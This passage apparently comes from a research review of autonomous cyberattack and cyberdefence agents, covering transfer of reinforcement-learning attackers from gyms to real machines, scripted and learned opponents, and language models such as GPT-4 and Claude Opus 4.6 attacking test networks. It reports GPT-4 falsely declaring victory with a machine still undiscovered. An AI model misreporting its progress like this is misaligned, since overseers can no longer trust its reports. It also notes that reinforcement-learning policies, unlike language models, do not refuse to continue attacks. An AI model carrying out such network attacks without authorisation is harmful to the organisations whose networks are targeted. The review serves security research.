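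The agent's successful retries came from its design. It had no memory, and a failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again. Such repetition would be useless against a patched server, as would the persistence that NASim encourages.

Janisch and colleagues conclude that the experiment verifies the simulator's realism. That seems too strong, because they built the virtual machines to contain the services the simulator describes, with exploits they knew would work. The test shows that a real network can be built to fit the simulator's abstraction, but networks built for other purposes may not fit it. They also describe only a single run, so there is no success rate. According to the main text, the agent had trained on the layout used in the test, but the appendix names a different layout.

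The NASimEmu paper also acknowledges that its emulator can't handle cases where a scan fails to distinguish two versions of a service, even though an exploit may work on only one of them. It adds that the varied scenarios choose each machine's software independently, whereas machines in a real department tend to resemble each other. Still, other researchers can run NASimEmu's emulator, but they can't use CybORG's to check its early transfer tests because it is unpublished.

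Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, in *PenGym* (2024), compared training in NASim with training on real machines. They rebuilt NASim's "tiny" scenario as three virtual machines and prepared two attacks, one that guessed passwords from a list, against accounts they had set up for it, and one that escalated privileges through a known flaw. They trained five agents in each environment with table-based Q-learning and tested each agent in both. The shortest possible attack took six steps.

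| Trained in | Tested in | Successful attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | NASim | 20 of 20 | 12.42 |
| NASim | PenGym | 20 of 20 | 11.95 |
| PenGym | NASim | 20 of 20 | 7.99 |
| PenGym | PenGym | 20 of 20 | 7.72 |
| Random agent | PenGym | 20 of 20 | 94.80 |

Agents trained in the simulator performed no worse on real machines. They took more steps than agents trained in PenGym, but they did so in both environments, so the move didn't cause the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it partly to random exploit failures in NASim, but they had set the exploit's chance of success to 0.999999 for training. Their other explanation, that one of the five NASim agents had learned badly, fits the numbers better. Trained agents finished sooner than the random agent, but the random agent also succeeded every time, which shows that any agent that kept trying would get into this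 network.

PenGym stores the result of each successful action and reuses it for the rest of the training run. This kept the average training time to 113 seconds, compared with 45 in NASim, even though a real privilege escalation took about 13 seconds the first time. But it also made the training less realistic, because the agent mostly practised on stored results, much as in CyGIL's generated simulator. If an exploit worked once but would have crashed the service on the next attempt, the agent would still have seen it succeed.

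The translation layer also hid an error in the original scenario. In NASim's "tiny" network, the attacker gains full control of a machine through its web-server process. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no way to do this directly on a recent operating system, so they connected the action to a flaw in a different program. The policy therefore carried over to real machines by using a different attack from the one it had learned in the simulator.

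*Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, 2024) extended the comparison to two larger scenarios and found a clear gap between agents trained in NASim and those trained in PenGym. In the middle scenario, NASim's agents did well in the simulator but took many steps on real machines, and their results varied widely. In the largest, they often failed, while PenGym's agents reached the goal in every trial. Nguyen then corrected errors in NASim's logic. Agents trained in the corrected simulator did about as well as PenGym's in the middle scenario and were only slightly worse and less stable in the largest. Most of the gap therefore came from fixable errors. But Nguyen found those errors by running agents on real machines, and they had made almost no difference in the smallest scenario, where successful transfer is easiest to demonstrate.

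### From one simulator to another

Most gyms lack an emulator, so researchers might at least check whether a policy still works under another simulator's rules. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, regard this as the same problem as transfer to real machines, since in both cases the new environment describes the network differently and offers different actions. Their method uses two mappings. One, φ, converts an observation s from the new environment into a form the policy understands. The other, ψ, converts the policy's choice into an action that the new environment accepts. With the original policy π, the attacker's action is

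a = ψ(π(φ(s))).

The shared form records how far the attack on each machine has progressed, from discovery through exploitation to data theft. The policy chooses which machine's attack to advance, or does nothing, and the wrapper supplies the action for the next stage. This policy makes even fewer of the decisions than NASimEmu's, which also chooses the technique.

Even when observations from two simulators are put in a shared form, the numbers can differ because one network is larger or its machines are quicker to discover. Saika and colleagues added an encoder, a neural network trained to make the two simulators' observations indistinguishable to a second neural network, which is trained to tell them apart. Training the encoder requires observations from both simulators, which a random agent can collect, but no rewards from the new one. The researchers call the transfer zero-shot because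 the policy itself gets no training in the new simulator. But on a real network, collecting the observations would mean sending in a random attacker first.

Policies trained with PPO in Cyberwheel were tested in NetSecGame, with 500 episodes for each of three random seeds and a limit of 25 steps per episode.

| Version | Episodes won in Cyberwheel | Episodes won in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | not given | 0.2% |
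| No matching of features | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Matched features | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Matched features and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Matching the features by hand made a large difference, but the encoder added nothing in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues stress that the encoder reduced the gap between the two simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. The gap shrank only because the policy with the encoder did much worse in Cyberwheel. A small gap is a poor goal in itself, since a policy that never won in either simulator would have no gap.

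The encoder seemed essential in CyberBattleSim, where the task was to capture eight machines in a chain. The version with the encoder won all 20 episodes. With matched features alone, the policy did nothing at every step and captured no machines. A random agent captured 2.6 machines on average but never won.

The 100 per cent win rate is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The task is short, the wrapper takes care of discovery, and the 20 episodes appear to use one chain, so they provide little evidence about other layouts. The random agent also seems to have chosen from CyberBattleSim's full list of actions, most of which are useless at any moment, while the transferred policy only had to pick a machine and the wrapper did the rest. A fairer baseline would choose at random through the same wrapper. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the success is due to the policy.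 Saika and colleagues consider CyberBattleSim less similar to Cyberwheel than NetSecGame is, so the higher win rate in CyberBattleSim probably reflects an easier task rather than better transfer.

Their evidence about real machines is much weaker. The abstract reports that, in emulated environments, transferred policies had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.085 from policies native to those environments, and calls this strong similarity. The measure compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

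JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here, P and Q are the proportions in which two policies used five types of action. The result is zero if the proportions are identical, even if one policy took its actions in a hopeless order or aimed them at the wrong machines.

A divergence of 0.085 is also not especially small. If one agent divides its actions equally between scans and exploits, and another uses 82 per cent scans and 18 per cent exploits, their divergence is about 0.085 in the version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1. The other common version uses natural logarithms and has a lower maximum, so 0.085 would mean an even bigger difference. Saika and colleagues don't say which version they used.

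The comparison within the study is also unconvincing. The policy that scored 0.085 was transferred from NetSecGame to NASim, and one transferred from Cyberwheel scored 0.087. The original Cyberwheel policy scored 0.111 but never won, so the measure barely distinguishes policies that won from one that didn't. Saika and colleagues give no success rate for transferred policies on the emulated machines. They leave full emulation results to future work and call direct emulation an open challenge, because exploits may not match the installed version of a program, and results may arrive late or only indirectly. Their study therefore supports limited transfer between simulators, but not yet transfer to real machines.

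### Larger tests, mostly of defenders

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds work on transfer through the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme. One group of contractors develops the agents and another evaluates them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. This separation is useful because the developers can't choose the test that makes their agent look best.

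QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes one such evaluation, in which contractors trained defenders in the simulator PrimAITE and QinetiQ moved the best one to a more realistic environment, PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communication network with two kinds of attacker and several kinds of user. QinetiQ assessed how well the users could still carry out their missions and whether the defender did harm when there was no attack. The move revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and QinetiQ suggests that more varied training would make agents more robust. The paper gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much performance the defender lost.

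The programme has also worked on attackers. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) presents CAESAR, a paired simulator and emulator whose designers started from the commands that real attack and defence tools offer. Miles reports that training this way was over 1,000 times as fast as training on a real system, and that his team had recently transferred agents into the emulator successfully for the first time. He doesn't say whether those agents were attackers or defenders, how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded.

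The most detailed test of transfer at a larger scale also involves defenders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a Swedish military cyber range with 37 virtual machines, simulated office workers and an automated attacker called Lore. The defenders first trained in a simulator for 2 million steps, with varied attackers, entry points and layouts. In the range, another translation layer turned the monitoring software's alerts into the simulator's terms. Every 30 seconds, if anything had changed, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other subnets or wait.

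Each episode lasted two hours. The defender received a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender itself had made unavailable. Lore either followed a direct route towards a payroll server or explored more widely. The table shows the average penalty for each defence with simulated workers present, so lower is better.

| Defence | Attacker on the direct route | Exploring attacker |
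|---|---|---|
| Five people with experience in log analysis | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| No action at all | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rules | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the attacker on the direct route, doing nothing led to less harm than using any of the automated defenders. They reacted to false alarms and shut down machines that the organisation needed, which did more harm than the attack. Human defenders did about as well as no action against this attacker. They did far better than all the other defenders against the other attacker, although only two people faced it.

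The agent trained with perfect alerts performed worse than a few fixed rules in every condition. A second agent, trained with a 1 per cent chance that an alert would be false or missing, did better than the rules. False alerts were more common in the range, at 3.3 per cent per time step for each kind of attack step, or roughly eight times in a two-hour episode. Adding a modest amount of realistic error to training therefore mattered more than the choice between learning and fixed rules.

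It is less certain that the better agent beats doing nothing against the exploring attacker. The agent's costs had a standard deviation of 4,745, and the 134 episodes give about eight per combination of defender, attacker and users. The standard error is therefore about 1,700 (4,745 ÷ √8), which is most of the agent's 2,300-point advantage.

Nyberg and colleagues also list what went wrong, and several of the faults were in the connection between agent and network. In an early version, cutting off a machine also cut off its monitoring, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. Simulated workers switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Lore didn't work properly for a number of rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they tried a defender that did nothing. The one mistake that remained throughout the evaluation was that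 the attacker's entry machine had no monitoring software, so the defender could never remove the attacker completely, although it could in the simulator.

An attacker depends on its translation layer in the same way. If a scan misses a service or the wrapper misreads a log, the policy acts on wrong information about the network. None of the attack studies above reports how often this happened. Where the size of their networks is known, it was also at most about a dozen machines, so no simulator-trained attacker has yet had a published test comparable to this one.

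### Abstraction as a safeguard

Microsoft described CyberBattleSim's abstraction as a safeguard against misuse, but in the same announcement it named realism as something to improve. Making the simulator more realistic would weaken that safeguard.

Microsoft's argument holds only as long as there is no wrapper to translate a CyberBattleSim policy's choices into actions outside the simulator. Once someone has written one, the policy can be as abstract as before and still direct real attacks. Janisch and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues have both published their wrappers as open-source software.

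So far, trained attackers seem to add little danger. NASimEmu's exploits use flaws that have been public since 2016 or earlier, and anyone who can operate the toolkit could already run them. The policy adds a sequence of choices, but on PenGym's three machines, random choices led to the same result in more steps. The policy would matter more on a large network, where random choices take too long and attract attention, but the evidence for transfer is also weakest there.

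Saika and colleagues argue for learned policies partly because language models sometimes refuse to continue an attack, which makes them unreliable for authorised security tests. A policy trained only by reinforcement learning does not refuse, which is a reason to take the longer-term risk seriously. If such policies were no longer too abstract to use against real networks, the remaining safeguards would be control over the tools and the security of the networks.

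Researchers can keep some of that control by not releasing the parts that act on real machines. Nyberg and colleagues published their simulator, their logs and the software that interprets alerts, but said they couldn't share the network or the automated attacker. This leaves less for an attacker to reuse. Other researchers can examine the data but can't independently repeat the experiment.

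## How much depends on the defenders, users and timing that the gym supplies?

The attack that works best in an undefended network can be a poor choice in a defended one, even if the machines and exploits are the same. Suppose an attacker can reach a target worth 100 points by either of two routes, and each attempt at an exploit costs 1 point. Route A needs three exploits that each succeed with probability 0.9. Route B needs two that each succeed with probability 0.7. An exploit with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so an attacker that can retry without limit expects to earn

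- route A: 100 − 3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 96.67
- route B: 100 − 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 97.14.

Route B is slightly better. Now suppose that a defender detects each failed attempt with probability d = 0.2 and then ends the attack. The attacker repeats each exploit until it works or gives the attack away, so it gets past that exploit with probability

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)d].

This comes to 0.9783 on route A and 0.9211 on route B. Route A reaches the target 0.9783³ = 93.6 per cent of the time, and route B 0.9211² = 84.8 per cent. After subtracting the penalty for attempts, A is worth about 90.4 points and B about 82.3. Even a 1 per cent chance of detecting each failure would make A the better route. An agent trained without a defender would learn route B, and its score would not show that such a small chance of detection reverses the choice.

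### Random and scripted opponents

NASim has no defender, and CyberBattleSim's defender acts at random. It checks a few machines at a time, finds the attacker on an infected one with a fixed probability, and reinstalls that machine over several steps. As Kunz and colleagues point out, this defender is part of the environment and not an agent, so it can't learn. Failed exploits also don't make it more likely to find the attacker. An attacker trained against it has reason to move quickly and hold several machines at once, but no reason to prefer the more reliable exploits of route A.

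The best-known scripted opponents come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The first two challenges, in 2021 and 2022, required a single defender for a small enterprise network. The third, also in 2022, required several defenders for a network of drones, and the fourth, in 2024, required five for a military base and its partners. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) says the challenges aim to build defenders that can counter attackers written for each scenario. For the second challenge, TTCP's *Call for Submissions* (2022) offered entrants attackers to test against beforehand.

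In the early challenges, the BLine attacker headed straight for the operational server, Meander took over each subnet in turn, and Sleep did nothing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), each defender faced all three in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. The winner of the first challenge trained one policy against BLine, another against Meander, and a third to choose between those two, so part of its skill lay in recognising which script was running. If an attacker behaved like neither, the third policy would have no good choice.

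*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning defender lost an average of 8.09 points to BLine, a scripted attacker, in 100-step games. The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the operational server is compromised, so BLine could have held the server for one step in up to 80 per cent of the games, or never held it. The paper concludes that, on average, the server was never compromised, but the score is not enough to establish how often even a scripted attacker succeeded.

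The attacker in CAGE 4 is more varied. It tracks how far it has got with each machine, and that stage determines the probabilities of its next action. For example, it can look for services with a fast scan, which has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert, or a quiet one, which takes three times as long and has a 25 per cent chance. The script picks either with equal probability, even when the defenders are responding to its scans. The attacker also starts with a permanent foothold in a contractor's network that no defender protects, so the challenge doesn't test whether an attacker could get in or survive a complete eviction.

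Rice and colleagues kept this attacker's actions and changed only its priorities. Their version tries to gain full control of machines sooner, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends most of its effort there on disrupting services. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against it, with KEEP's average score falling from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

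A CAGE 4 score therefore measures how one defender performed against one set of attacker behaviours. It also combines the attacker's effects with other penalties, such as those for work that users couldn't do and for restoring machines. The restoration penalty makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker. The score doesn't show how often attacks succeeded or how a better attacker would perform.

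### Attackers trained against a particular defender

Unlike a script, a learning attacker can look for a defender's weaknesses. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) tested four CAGE 4 defenders against the standard script and two kinds of trained attacker. For each defender, they trained one attacker with PPO. They also trained a language model to plan an attack from logs of earlier attacks, and a second model turned the plan into a program.

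| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Decentralised PPO defenders | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The PPO attackers increased the defenders' losses by 36 per cent on average, but one of them did much less damage than the script. When a learned attacker does badly, the defender may be strong or the attacker's training may have failed. Here, the script's result shows that a better attack existed, so the training had failed. Developers who tested the defender only against the learned attacker couldn't have known this.

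The language-model planner increased losses by 628 per cent on average, but against H-MARL Expert it did almost exactly as much damage as the attacker whose priorities Rice and colleagues had set by hand. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that an unsophisticated attacker could have done much of the damage. The planner study also tested a Cyberwheel defender, whose reward fell from 4,575 to 36 against the planner and to −66 against a PPO attacker. Masukawa and colleagues describe that reward as reflecting the defender's success with decoys, so an attacker could reduce it by avoiding decoys, whether or not it did much harm elsewhere.

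An attacker may also gain abilities that the defender has never faced. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) tested KEEP defenders against BLine, Meander and learned attackers for 1,000 episodes per combination. The original defender scored about −15 against BLine and −17 against Meander. Against a learned attacker with the original actions, its score fell to −42, but the attacker never achieved its objective. With a new stealth action, a learned attacker succeeded 71 per cent of the time and the defender's score fell to −758.

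After the defender adapted, its score in the stealth scenario recovered to −55, and the attacker's success rate fell to 8 per cent. But the adapted defenders all did slightly worse than the original against the two scripts, BLine and Meander. A leaderboard that used only those scripts would have ranked the original defender first, even though it was far more vulnerable to the new attacks.

### Users as cover and as a way in

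Ordinary users help an attacker in two ways. Their activity produces false alarms that hide the attack, and the need to keep them working limits what the defender can do. Neither NASim nor CyberBattleSim simulates ordinary users.

CAGE 4 puts a simulated user on every machine. Users do local work or connect to services at random, and each action has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alert. If ten users act at every step, they cause an average of 0.1 false alerts per step. An attacker that runs one fast scan every ten steps adds an average of 0.075 genuine alerts per step, which is about 43 per cent of the total. If it uses quiet scans instead, it adds only 0.025, and the share drops to 20 per cent. Without users, every alert would be genuine, and the defender could safely respond to all of them. The gym's designer sets the number of users and their false-alert rate, and so in effect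 decides how hard it is to tell the attacker's activity from false alerts.

Users in CAGE 4 occasionally open a phishing email or connect to a compromised service, which can also give the attacker a new foothold. The attacker doesn't have to write a convincing email or choose whom to send it to, so some of its progress is due to chance.

The users' behaviour is still simple. They choose services at random, so an attacker has no regular working hours to blend into and no administrator's habits to learn. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing simulated users on real logs or statistical models of network activity, and including harmless irregularities that make detection harder. More realistic users would matter most to an attacker that relies on stolen credentials, because a login looks suspicious only when it differs from how people normally log in.

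### Turns, durations and deadlines

Many gyms make the attacker, users and defender act in a fixed order, although on a real network they all act at once. The order can change the result considerably. In the experiment by Bates and colleagues, for example, the defender moved after the attacker. If the attacker had moved second, each new capture would have lasted at least until the next step. Hicks and colleagues advise against taking turns unless the real problem has a natural order. They suggest that designers who keep turns for convenience should test how much the trained policies depend on turn-taking.

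Treating all actions as equally long can remove a choice the attacker would otherwise face. In CAGE 4, an exploit takes four steps, and privilege escalation and disruption take two each. If every action succeeds, an attack that begins with the one-step fast scan takes 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9 steps, and one that begins with the three-step quiet scan takes 11. The attacker has to decide whether a lower risk of detection is worth the delay. If every action took one step, both attacks would take four steps and the quiet scan would always be better.

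Episodes also impose a deadline. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders gain access to a network months or years before they use it. An attacker with 500 steps and a discount factor has little reason to wait for an investigation to end. The workshop's paper recommends event-driven time, in which actions overlap and take as long as they need, but its only example is the gym R3ACE, demonstrated on a very small problem.

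### Patching and isolation in CAGE 2

The options a gym gives its defender matter as much as the defender's skill. Besides the patching rule described earlier, Tholl and colleagues let CAGE 2's defender isolate a machine, which cuts all its connections. Attacks to or from that machine then fail, and network scans no longer find it. But isolation doesn't remove the attacker, who can carry on as soon as the defender reconnects the machine. A learning attacker might therefore benefit from waiting, or from capturing a second machine as a reserve, though the study didn't test this.

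The penalty for isolation also affects the game. The defender loses 0.5 points for isolating the operational server, and 10 points for each step of disruption to it in CAGE 2. Even if the isolation penalty applies at every step, a defender that isolates the server for a whole 32-step episode loses only 16 points, less than it would lose from two steps of disruption. A defender could learn to protect the server by making it unavailable, and an attacker trained against this defender would be preparing for an organisation that disconnects its most important machine.

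Tholl and colleagues also removed the defender's decoys, arguing that decoys suit a separate training environment better than a live response. An attacker in this version therefore faces no fake services. Each change to the defender's options gives the attacker a different problem, even though researchers may still call the game CAGE 2.

### Training both sides against each other

One response to weak opponents is to let both sides learn, most obviously by training an attacker against the current defender, then a defender against that attacker, and so on. The two routes from the beginning of this section show what can go wrong. Suppose the defender wants to keep the attacker's reward low but can watch only one route, where it detects failures with probability 0.2 as before.

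| Attacker's choice | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 90.4 | 96.7 |
| Route B | 97.1 | 82.3 |

If the defender watches A, the attacker learns to take B. The defender then learns to watch B, so the attacker returns to A, and the defender follows. Each new policy beats the last opponent, but neither side makes lasting progress. Each side may also forget how to deal with earlier opponents because it no longer practises against them.

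In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides randomise. The attacker takes route A about 70 per cent of the time, and the defender watches it about 68 per cent of the time. The attacker then earns about 92.4 points by either route, and the defender can't reduce this by watching route A more or less often.

A real policy makes thousands of decisions, so nobody can write out the whole table in advance. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a method called policy-space response oracles that builds it gradually:

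1. Start with a few attackers and defenders, and simulate every pairing to estimate what it is worth to each side.
2. Find an equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives a mixture of policies for each side.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the table and repeat until neither new policy improves on its side's mixture.

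Because each learner faces a mixture that can include old opponents, it has less opportunity to overfit to the latest one. The result is usually judged by its exploitability,

ε = max{maxᵢ (Dq)ᵢ − pᵀDq, maxⱼ (Ap)ⱼ − qᵀAp},

where p and q are the defender's and attacker's mixtures, and D and A are the tables of what each pairing is worth to them. This is the most that either side could gain by switching to a single policy. If the attacker always took route A and the defender always watched it, the attacker could gain 6.7 points by switching to B, so the exploitability would be 6.7. At the equilibrium, it is zero.

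Filling in the table takes many simulations, since ten policies on each side make 100 pairings and adding one to each side creates 21 more. Lanier and colleagues prove that errors in the table matter only in proportion to how often the opponent's mixture uses the policy concerned. They therefore simulate the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predict the rest with a learned model. In CyGym and in a new game about networks of language-model agents, their method found the least exploitable strategies when few simulations were available.

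The exploitability formula compares the mixtures only with policies already in the table, so a defender can look unexploitable and still lose to a kind of attack that training never found. The failed PPO attacker in the *Trident* experiments shows that this is a practical concern.

The simulation's rules also influence which side wins. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender in a zero-sum simulation, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. After a volatile start, the defender, which could set traps and limit the rate of attempts, stayed ahead for most of 50,000 episodes. The study emphasises the role of reward design and training schedules, so the result is better evidence about that simulation than about whether defence is generally easier.

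*CyGym* does not assume that the game is zero-sum, which makes sense because a defender who shuts down a server loses its use without the attacker gaining anything. Its case study is based on Volt Typhoon, a real intrusion campaign. However, few gym studies have looked at how opponents adapt to each other, according to the literature review in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*.

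### AI attackers against AI defenders in two cyber ranges

Many cyber ranges, including the UK AI Security Institute's, also lack an active opponent. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) put language-model agents on both sides in two ranges. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini, and it had administrative access and 30 minutes to prepare. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, defender and range, and each lasted about six hours.

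All ten runs in the enterprise range, a company network of about 20 machines, ended in compromise. The attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. In eight runs, it took control of the defenders' own management software, which still had its preset credentials. The other range, a military exercise, contained a health organisation and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. The study classes nine of the ten runs there as successful defences and one as a draw.

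Two of these classifications are doubtful. The study counts an attack as a compromise if it gains control of the whole domain or at least three machines, and as defended if it gains no more than one machine. In one enterprise run, the attacker took two machines and got no further than the edge of the network, yet the study counts the run as a compromise. In one military run, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended early, and the study counts that run as defended. The contrast between the ranges is still large, but not quite as absolute as the totals suggest.

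The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Seven of the 11 authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and the harness, the software that let the models use tools and run the attack. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both networks. The paper declares no competing interests. These ties are a reason for caution about the claim that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic outcomes as Opus, especially as alias2-mini lost about twice as many machines in the enterprise range.

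Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout was the dominant factor, but their experiment can't establish this, because the two ranges also differed in their passwords and software, and all 20 runs included the defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, provides some of the missing comparisons, with the same attacking model in the same ranges.

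| Range | Defender | Time | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None, five sessions | about 48 h | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
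| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours to win even without an opponent. A six-hour run would therefore probably have fallen well short of full control anyway, and a fairer estimate of the defender's effect is the difference between three machines and none. Even that may overstate the effect of the defender, alias2-mini, which set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in that run mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

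For the enterprise range, they report that Opus reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. But the first undefended session also ended with six captured machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The longer time to compromise is better evidence that the defender helped, though it comes from a single run. To separate the effects of the network and the defender, researchers would need repeated runs of equal length, with and without a defender, on versions of the range that differ only in layout or only in passwords.

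Balassone and colleagues suggest that such agents could eventually train against each other, but warn that the training may converge very slowly. At six hours each, a thousand runs would take 250 days unless many ranges operated in parallel.

The April study also tested defenders in MHBench, an open-source range. In a 30-machine network with no defenders, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, which are markers placed on the target machines. When defenders could protect every machine, they used firewall rules to make every server unreachable, and the attacker captured no flags. The score counted only captured flags, so the defenders were not penalized for cutting off the whole network.

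## What changed when language models became the attack agents?

Language models changed where an attack agent's skill comes from. A gym-trained policy learns an attack by practising it, while a language model has general knowledge of computers and security before it sees the network. It can also write commands outside a predefined list. In the older gyms, language models with no practice have beaten policies trained for tens of thousands of episodes. Trained policies have still won some of these comparisons, mostly when a defender was present.

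### How each kind of agent chooses an action

When a scan finds a database server, a gym-trained policy gets a 1 in its table of inputs and picks an action from its fixed list. It has learned that certain actions tend to earn reward when that entry is 1. The entry carries no information about what a database is, so the policy would have learned the same thing if the gym's designer had called the program "service 3".

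A language model works through a harness:

1. The harness writes a prompt containing the goal, the rules, what the attacker has found so far and its latest actions.
2. The model generates text, often some reasoning followed by an action.
3. The harness extracts the action and runs it.
4. The harness adds the output, including any error message, to the next prompt.

The language model is still a policy in the formal sense. If an action a consists of the pieces of text w₁ to wₙ, and h is the prompt, its probability is

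π(a | h) = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | h, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A language model can use any text as an action, so its possible actions are unlimited. Choosing among them at random would almost never produce a useful command, but the model's earlier training on ordinary text has already made sensible commands far more likely than nonsense, whereas a gym-trained policy has to learn from reward which actions are sensible.

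A language model can also read the error message in step 4 and rewrite its command. In NASim, the agent learns only that an action failed and roughly why, and it can respond only with another action from the list. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of this research, describes a test by Happe and colleagues on an enterprise network. The models corrected their own mistakes and needed no reference material on penetration testing, but the results varied from run to run.

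### GPT-4 in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim

Most gyms accept only actions from a set list, so they can't test whether a language model can write or repair commands, but they do allow a direct comparison with trained policies. In *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues (2023) introduced NetSecGame and had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the attacker, which had to find specific data on one of five servers and send it outside the network. The network had one office computer in the small version and five in the full version.

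At each step, the harness first prompted GPT-4 to list the known information and available actions, then to choose the best action. This two-stage design is a form of ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and action. The table shows the share of games won within 60 steps.

| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
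| Random, but never repeats an action | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Q-learning, after 50,000 episodes | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4 won every game that had no defender, without any training in the gym. On the small network, it took about 17 moves on average, as estimated from its average return, while eight human players averaged about 18 over 22 informal sessions. The preprint of *Out of the Cage* describes the players as having varying security knowledge, but the 2024 conference version calls them experts, so it's hard to say how skilled they were.

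The second row shows how much winning depended on not wasting moves. Actions never failed in these tests, so repeating one gained nothing, and a random attacker that avoided repeats won about half its games on the small network. The older GPT-3.5-turbo got stuck repeating actions. It won no games with a single prompt and a third of them with ReAct.

The defender looked for repeated actions and ended the game when it detected the attacker. The Q-learning agent did better with this defender than without it. Rigaki and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid repetition by being caught. GPT-4 could not learn from one game to the next, and its prompt contained nothing about avoiding detection. GPT-4 sometimes scanned every machine in turn, which the defender detected.

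Two details make the 71 to 50 result on the full network less certain. GPT-4 played only 30 games per setting, so the 95 per cent margin of error on its score is about 18 percentage points. Q-learning also had an easier task, because the addresses in its network stayed the same while those in GPT-4's changed from game to game. Still, the comparison shows that training gives an agent experience of a particular opponent, an advantage that knowledge of security doesn't automatically replace.

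On CyberBattleSim's ten-machine chain, GPT-4 and a DQN agent both won all ten games. The DQN agent, trained for only 50 episodes, took 22.3 steps on average, almost the minimum of 22, while GPT-4 took 31. In early trials GPT-4 sometimes declared that it had won with one machine still undiscovered, so the researchers falsely told it in the prompt that the network had more than 20 computers. Rewriting a prompt after watching the agent fail is much the same job as adjusting a reward.

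### New addresses, and what the model may already know

The NetSecGame study by Ondřej and colleagues, which changed only the network's addresses, also tested a language model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b won 95 per cent of its games on the unfamiliar addresses (250 of 263). The best of the trained agents, Q-learning with concepts, won 66 per cent after 331,000 training episodes. The language model also won in fewer steps, about 28 compared with 50.

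New addresses are a much harder test for an agent trained on old ones. The language model hadn't been trained on the old addresses, so it treated new ones like any others. It failed mostly for a different reason. In 12 of its 13 losses, it used up its allowance of invalid actions, often after getting into a loop. Ondřej and colleagues caution that they didn't match the agents for computing power. Training the language model took far more of it, though someone else had done that training.

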